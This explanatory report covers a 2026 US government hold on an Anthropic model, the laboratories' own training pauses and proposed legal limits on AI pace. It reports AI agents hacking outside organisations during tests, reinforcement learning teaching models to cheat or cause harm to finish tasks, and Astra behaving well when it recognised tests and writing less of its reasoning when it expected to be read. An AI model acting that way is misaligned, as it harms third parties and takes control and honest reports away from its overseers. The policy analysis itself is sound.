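The White House replies that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The order does leave those decisions to them, but no developer is known to have released a model against the government's wishes since June, so nobody knows whether officials would punish one that did. No model is known to have failed the review, either. A real licensing system would include published criteria, a formal decision and a way to appeal. Without them, a developer cannot easily tell what it has to do, or challenge an official who asks for too much.

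The Fable 5 order counts as a binding constraint and the request to OpenAI as a signal, but OpenAI had good reason to think that ignoring the signal would bring a binding order. That threat remains, because as of July the government had not repealed an unenforced Biden-era rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. According to National Law Review, the Commerce Department could start enforcing the rule without notice.

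Secrecy weakens the system even for people who want strict controls. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. McGuire, who supports regulating AI, wrote on X that the US cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for the most important technology in the world, according to Fortune (2026).

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend a model, and to make emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. The first requirement might have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, but the time limit would not have shortened it, because it lasted 19 days.

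Trump signed an accord with AI companies in September. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those steps may improve safety, but neither they nor the accord settles when the government can hold back a release.

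### Who prompted the action

Public alarm was already high in May, but Trump dropped the stricter draft that month. The order he signed deals mainly with hacking, not with the pace of AI, jobs or superintelligence. The shutdown followed a report by specialists within three days of Fable 5's launch, before most of the public could have formed a view of the model. It would very probably have happened without any public alarm.

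Companies had a much more direct role. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview led officials to reconsider their policy. Amazon then supplied the report that triggered the order. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem in a call with the administration the day before the letter. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security, so it is unclear who approached whom.

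Amazon's motives are unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so the shutdown cost it money, but it also builds its own models. It may simply have reported a problem that worried its researchers. Amazon did not have the power to shut Fable 5 down, and officials chose a much harsher response than asking for a repair.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may help to explain that choice. The two had been in a legal fight for months over the company's refusal to loosen limits on military use, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. But the dispute cannot explain why officials also restricted GPT-5.6. Most likely, concern about hacking caused both interventions and bad relations made the one against Anthropic harsher.

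If so, the episode could weaken future reviews. Anthropic and Amazon both disclosed information about a model's dangers, and the resulting shutdown hurt both companies. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if that information can be used against them.

### Whether training slowed

Neither the order nor the requests to OpenAI limited training, and neither company is known to have postponed a training run because of them. The episode could still have slowed development in a few ways.

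The most direct was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost the right to use the company's best models in their work. Suppose they made up a third of its researchers and were 20% less productive for all 19 days. The company would have lost:

1/3 × 0.2 × 19 = 1.3 days of research

Both percentages are guesses, but even if every researcher had been foreign, the loss would have been under four days. The researchers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8.

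The crisis also took up the time of senior technical staff at both companies, who travelled to Washington and worked on safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking by moving staff from other teams. This reassignment may have taken more effort away from the next model than the order did, though Anthropic chose to do it.

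The August framework could have a larger effect because it limits employees' access during the review. If a new model lets a laboratory work 1.5 times as fast and its staff lose the model for 30 days, they do only the work that would have taken 20 days with it, so the laboratory falls ten days behind. This is close to a worst case, since the framework limits access rather than banning it. Thibault Sottiaux also claimed that Astra sped up OpenAI's plans while most customers were still waiting for it, which suggests that staff had plenty of access at some point before the launch.

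The later releases don't show a slowdown either. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and OpenAI released Astra about two months after GPT-5.6. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers October, four months after the shutdown. A delay of a day or two in June would be too small to appear in any of these figures, so the best estimate of the delay to training is between zero and a few days.

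## Pauses the laboratories imposed on themselves

The US government held back finished models in June 2026 but did not limit training. From August, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, although no law required it.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers soon wrote similar ones. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains how the policy works. The company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, the company promises to hold it back until those safeguards are ready.

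Nobody outside the company enforces such a policy, and Anthropic has changed its own more than once. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the promised detailed definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson said the 2023 text was outdated because a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

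In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports two explanations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or a law, but neither had followed. He also thought a company that stopped alone would lose credibility on the risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies, said the promise had pressured staff to understate what a model could do.

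Karnofsky is right that if finding a danger halts the company, the people who look for dangers have a reason not to find any. But dropping the promise to halt solves this only by making the finding matter less. Anthropic said it would keep its original commitments whenever it had a substantial lead over its rivals, but leads at the frontier usually last weeks, so that exception will rarely apply.

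OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, still committed the company to stop developing a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had worked out better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, points to a clause from 2025 that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

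These pledges were poor predictors of actual pauses. Anthropic, which had withdrawn its pledge, stopped some training that summer for at least as long as OpenAI, which still had one.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Both companies paused after AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests. The dates below are when the companies made their announcements, and most come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

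- **OpenAI, 21 July:** its agents hacked Hugging Face during a security test, and News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* (2026) adds that they also got into accounts at four other services.
- **Anthropic, 30 July:** the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- **UK AI Security Institute, late July:** it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).
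- **Meta, 5 August:** a misconfigured test let its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company.
- **Google, 18 September:** after questions from the Wall Street Journal, the company disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test or doing harm to finish a task. This helps explain why OpenAI stopped RL but not pre-training in August.

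### What stopped, and what it cost

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It said the same day that it would slow the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers.

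Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI had also paused many smaller jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. Other research and product work continued.

OpenAI said the changes came at "great cost" but gave no figure. News.at reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its engineers from other projects to closing security gaps. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in even $15 million in less than three hours, so the engineers' time was almost certainly the larger expense.

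The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did, because the pause happened once and the monitoring will slow every later run. It adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model rather than updating it, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model has to attempt every task. If half the computing in a 100-day run is inference, monitoring all of it would lengthen the run to about 110 days on the same chips.

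Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that after two of the July incidents it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

OpenAI stopped again that month, announcing on 25 September a pause in training its most advanced models. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman later described a September halt to training and evaluation as a real competitive sacrifice. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

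| Company | What stopped | When | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | RL training of models intended for release | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August | At least until mid-September |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | After the late July incidents | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most advanced models | September | Unclear |
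| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra by early December |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until its misuse filters improve |

### Which stage the six weeks cover

Reports of Anthropic's November announcement differ on what the six-week delay applies to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to a model's public release, while WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes a delay to pre-training.

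When Amodei published his essay, he summarised it as saying that Anthropic had delayed "pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". The essay also describes a separate pause in general releases, which has no end date and lasts until Anthropic improves its classifiers for detecting misuse. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

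Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, so the pause in releases must have been recent or partial. The delay to pre-training is partial, since smaller research projects continue. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

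Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. But it also gives the best reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

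How much Anthropic lost through the delay is less clear. Chips were scarce that year, and a company that postponed a big training run could use some of its chips to serve customers, so Anthropic may have lost less than if its chips had sat idle for six weeks.

### Testing the companies' reasons

Both companies paused training in August, within weeks of learning what their agents had done. Public alarm does not explain the pauses well, because polls had found much the same level of alarm in February and May, when neither company is known to have stopped training. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing came after the pauses.

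OpenAI's explanations vary a little. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. Emmanuel Marill, who runs OpenAI in Europe, said the company stopped when it saw that the model's alignment was imperfect. These accounts are compatible because they all concern problems that OpenAI found in its own models.

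Marill also said the halt came before any public announcement. Axios supports this, having reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was slowing its testing. A company that mainly wanted credit would probably have announced the pause sooner. But the breach had been in the news since 21 July, so the timing does not rule out public pressure.

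Some people in the industry attributed the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of 28 July. The timing is consistent with this, since the letter appeared between the first incidents and the announcements. However, the incidents also helped to prompt the letter, so both companies might have paused without it. They did have good reason to listen, because they need many of the signatories to build their next models. If the letter did influence them, the pressure came from experts rather than from the public.

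Public alarm most plausibly influenced a pause in late September, when OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Brockman signed the White House accord. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by the 11th, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), and Altman told employees that week that OpenAI might adjust its pace. Another break-in by an OpenAI agent in the week of the accord would have been a political disaster. Still, the company's researchers had raised a specific problem, after two months of similar ones, so public alarm probably added urgency to a decision OpenAI had good internal reasons to make.

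Elections did not cause Anthropic's delay to pre-training, at least not directly. The prospectus disclosed it eight days before the November vote.

Plans to sell shares are a more popular explanation. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to go public. Tech Trenches finds similar coincidences throughout the year. But Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any statement would have come near a launch or a funding round.

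The order of events in the autumn also counts against this theory. The prospectus listed slower progress as a business risk, and Amodei used the delay to make a public argument only after the shares were sold. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay. The essay may not have caused the rise, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. But investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do much harm.

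### The time lost

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*), 27 days after it said it would slow the release. The pause in training had lasted 14 days, so Astra was probably delayed by two to four weeks. It still arrived only eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

GPT-6.1 was ready for rollout 25 days later. By early December customers had GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so OpenAI's decision kept an improved version from them for less than ten weeks. The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI's largest run was still on hold in mid-September. Any delay from that hold would affect a later model.

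Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google, Meta and xAI have no publicly known training pauses.

The August pauses may have slowed the field a little, because OpenAI and Anthropic probably stopped at overlapping times, so neither could use the other's pause to get ahead. The overlap can't have been longer than OpenAI's two weeks, and both companies continued some work, so the field probably lost between a few days and two weeks.

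Anthropic's six-week delay has not yet postponed the release of a public model. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Progress has also sped up, so at the rate METR measured, six weeks at Anthropic now bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2024 and 2025. But customers will lose little if OpenAI or Google releases an equally good model in the meantime.

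The longest pause by a laboratory came earlier and affected only release. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The public knew about the model for only the last two of those four months. Some of the wait before that may have been ordinary testing.

A pause also has to produce something useful. OpenAI's August pause clearly improved its security and monitoring, but OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers had told it that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. According to Rodriguez, about half the time the model recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not continue in real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it detected that someone would read it.

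### Why companies that want to slow down still race

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot, and Amodei chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, which began anyway, and that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

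Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the table, companies A and B each choose whether to pace their work or race. A higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if they both paced.

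This result depends on the numbers. If A thinks that winning a reckless race might mean losing control of its own model, it may value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to pace as long as B does, and its main problem would be trusting B to do so. Altman and Brockman describe something like this when they say it is hard to hold back without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

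Repeating the game can also help. Suppose the companies make the same choice every few months, and A will race forever if B races once. If B races now, it gets 4 points instead of 3, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. B should pace if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

That threat works only if A can see what B is doing, but training runs are largely hidden from outsiders. It also fails if both expect one round to settle the race, as some researchers expect self-improving AI to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

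OpenAI and Anthropic paused even though they had no agreement. The pauses were short and covered only part of their work, so they risked much less than the 0 in the table. Racing also had drawbacks for the companies, since agents that hack strangers bring lawsuits and investigations. Altman said in August that OpenAI would act alone until the field agreed on standards, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

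A laboratory that pauses alone will fall further behind its rivals if AI takes over more of the research. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause currently gives rivals about a month of progress. If a rival's AI could do all the work of its researchers, the same pause might give it several months of progress.

A law can change the payoffs for everyone. In the table, any penalty for racing of more than one point makes pacing a company's better choice, whatever the other company does.

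### Stopping until safeguards exist

In his November essay, Amodei suggests two ways a law could control the pace. The government could block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, or it could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He is open to both but prefers the first, because it gives companies that want to move faster a reason to make their models safer. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, could decide when a halt is necessary.

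OpenAI published a similar proposal on the same day. Developers would have to prove they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with the ability to monitor the model. The thresholds would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common test. The proposal does not specify a threshold, a date or an enforcer.

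This approach is attractive because a halt lasts only as long as the problem does. A company with good evidence of safety would hardly have to wait. But Astra shows how weak that evidence can be when a model recognises that it is being tested. Rodriguez raises another objection, that a checkpoint catches a dangerous model only after it exists, when thieves could steal it or the model could try to escape.

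Lifland and colleagues would go further and set a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors estimating the actual level. Their example is a limit of 1% a month on the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. A risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year. The assessors would need a credible way to tell 1% from 3%, which nobody has yet. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

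### Limits on compute and on AI researchers

A limit on computing power needs no judgement about whether a model is safe. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, and few would want to publish their best methods for building stronger models.

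The remaining 5% would be available for everything else. A laboratory that now uses half its compute for training and research would have a tenth as much for that work. The 145-day training run in the earlier chip example would then take about four years.

This is a drastic slowdown, but it would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a fixed amount of compute will achieve in a year what would take 2.8 times as much today. The government would therefore have to measure what models can do and adjust the limits, as Lifland and colleagues propose, which would bring back some of the difficulties of testing.

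Another approach is to limit the use of new models in AI research. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. A simple formula shows the cost:

days lost = *W* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

Here *W* is the wait in days, and *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one.

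| Wait | *s* = 1.2 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 9 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 270 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |

Under the rule, a laboratory gives up little while a new model is only slightly more useful than the old one, but much more if AI starts to speed up its own development. The rule therefore suits the danger Amodei describes better than a fixed limit on compute does. The table also shows that Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a small sacrifice.

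Enforcement would be difficult because safety research is exempt from the pause, and a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it more capable. Anthropic itself decides whether such a project at the company counts as safety research.

### China and the leading firms

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He defends shorter delays, arguing that American companies have some lead to spare and that export controls can hold China back.

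The earlier estimates give a rough test of this objection. If a company built three new models a year, and each made research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait on each model would set it back 90 days a year. A Chinese competitor that kept its own pace could then close a seven-month gap in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from. On the same assumptions, a nine-month wait would set the company back 270 days a year, more than the whole gap. The objection is therefore much stronger against long unilateral delays than against the ones Amodei proposes.

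The objection that a pause would mean losing the race to China does not apply if China joins the pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects mainly to losing the race or to stopping at all.

The other common objection is that rules would protect the leading firms. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for audits and waiting periods, unlike a smaller company trying to catch up.

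This is a good argument against audits, which have fixed costs, but a weaker one against speed limits, which restrict the companies at the frontier first and give those behind them time to catch up. Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier. But it would burden a company just as it became a serious competitor, so the threshold would need careful design.

Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. That concern is reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown, which the government ordered without publishing its evidence. A weak regulator would be a problem too. Thezvi doubts that audits and risk reports would do much to restrain a company determined to game them, and says the laboratories have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

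Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than Amodei's essay. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, though Anthropic said after criticism that it would revise that part. Amodei's November essay opposes broad limits on state laws and calls for much stronger federal powers, but it does not name a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.
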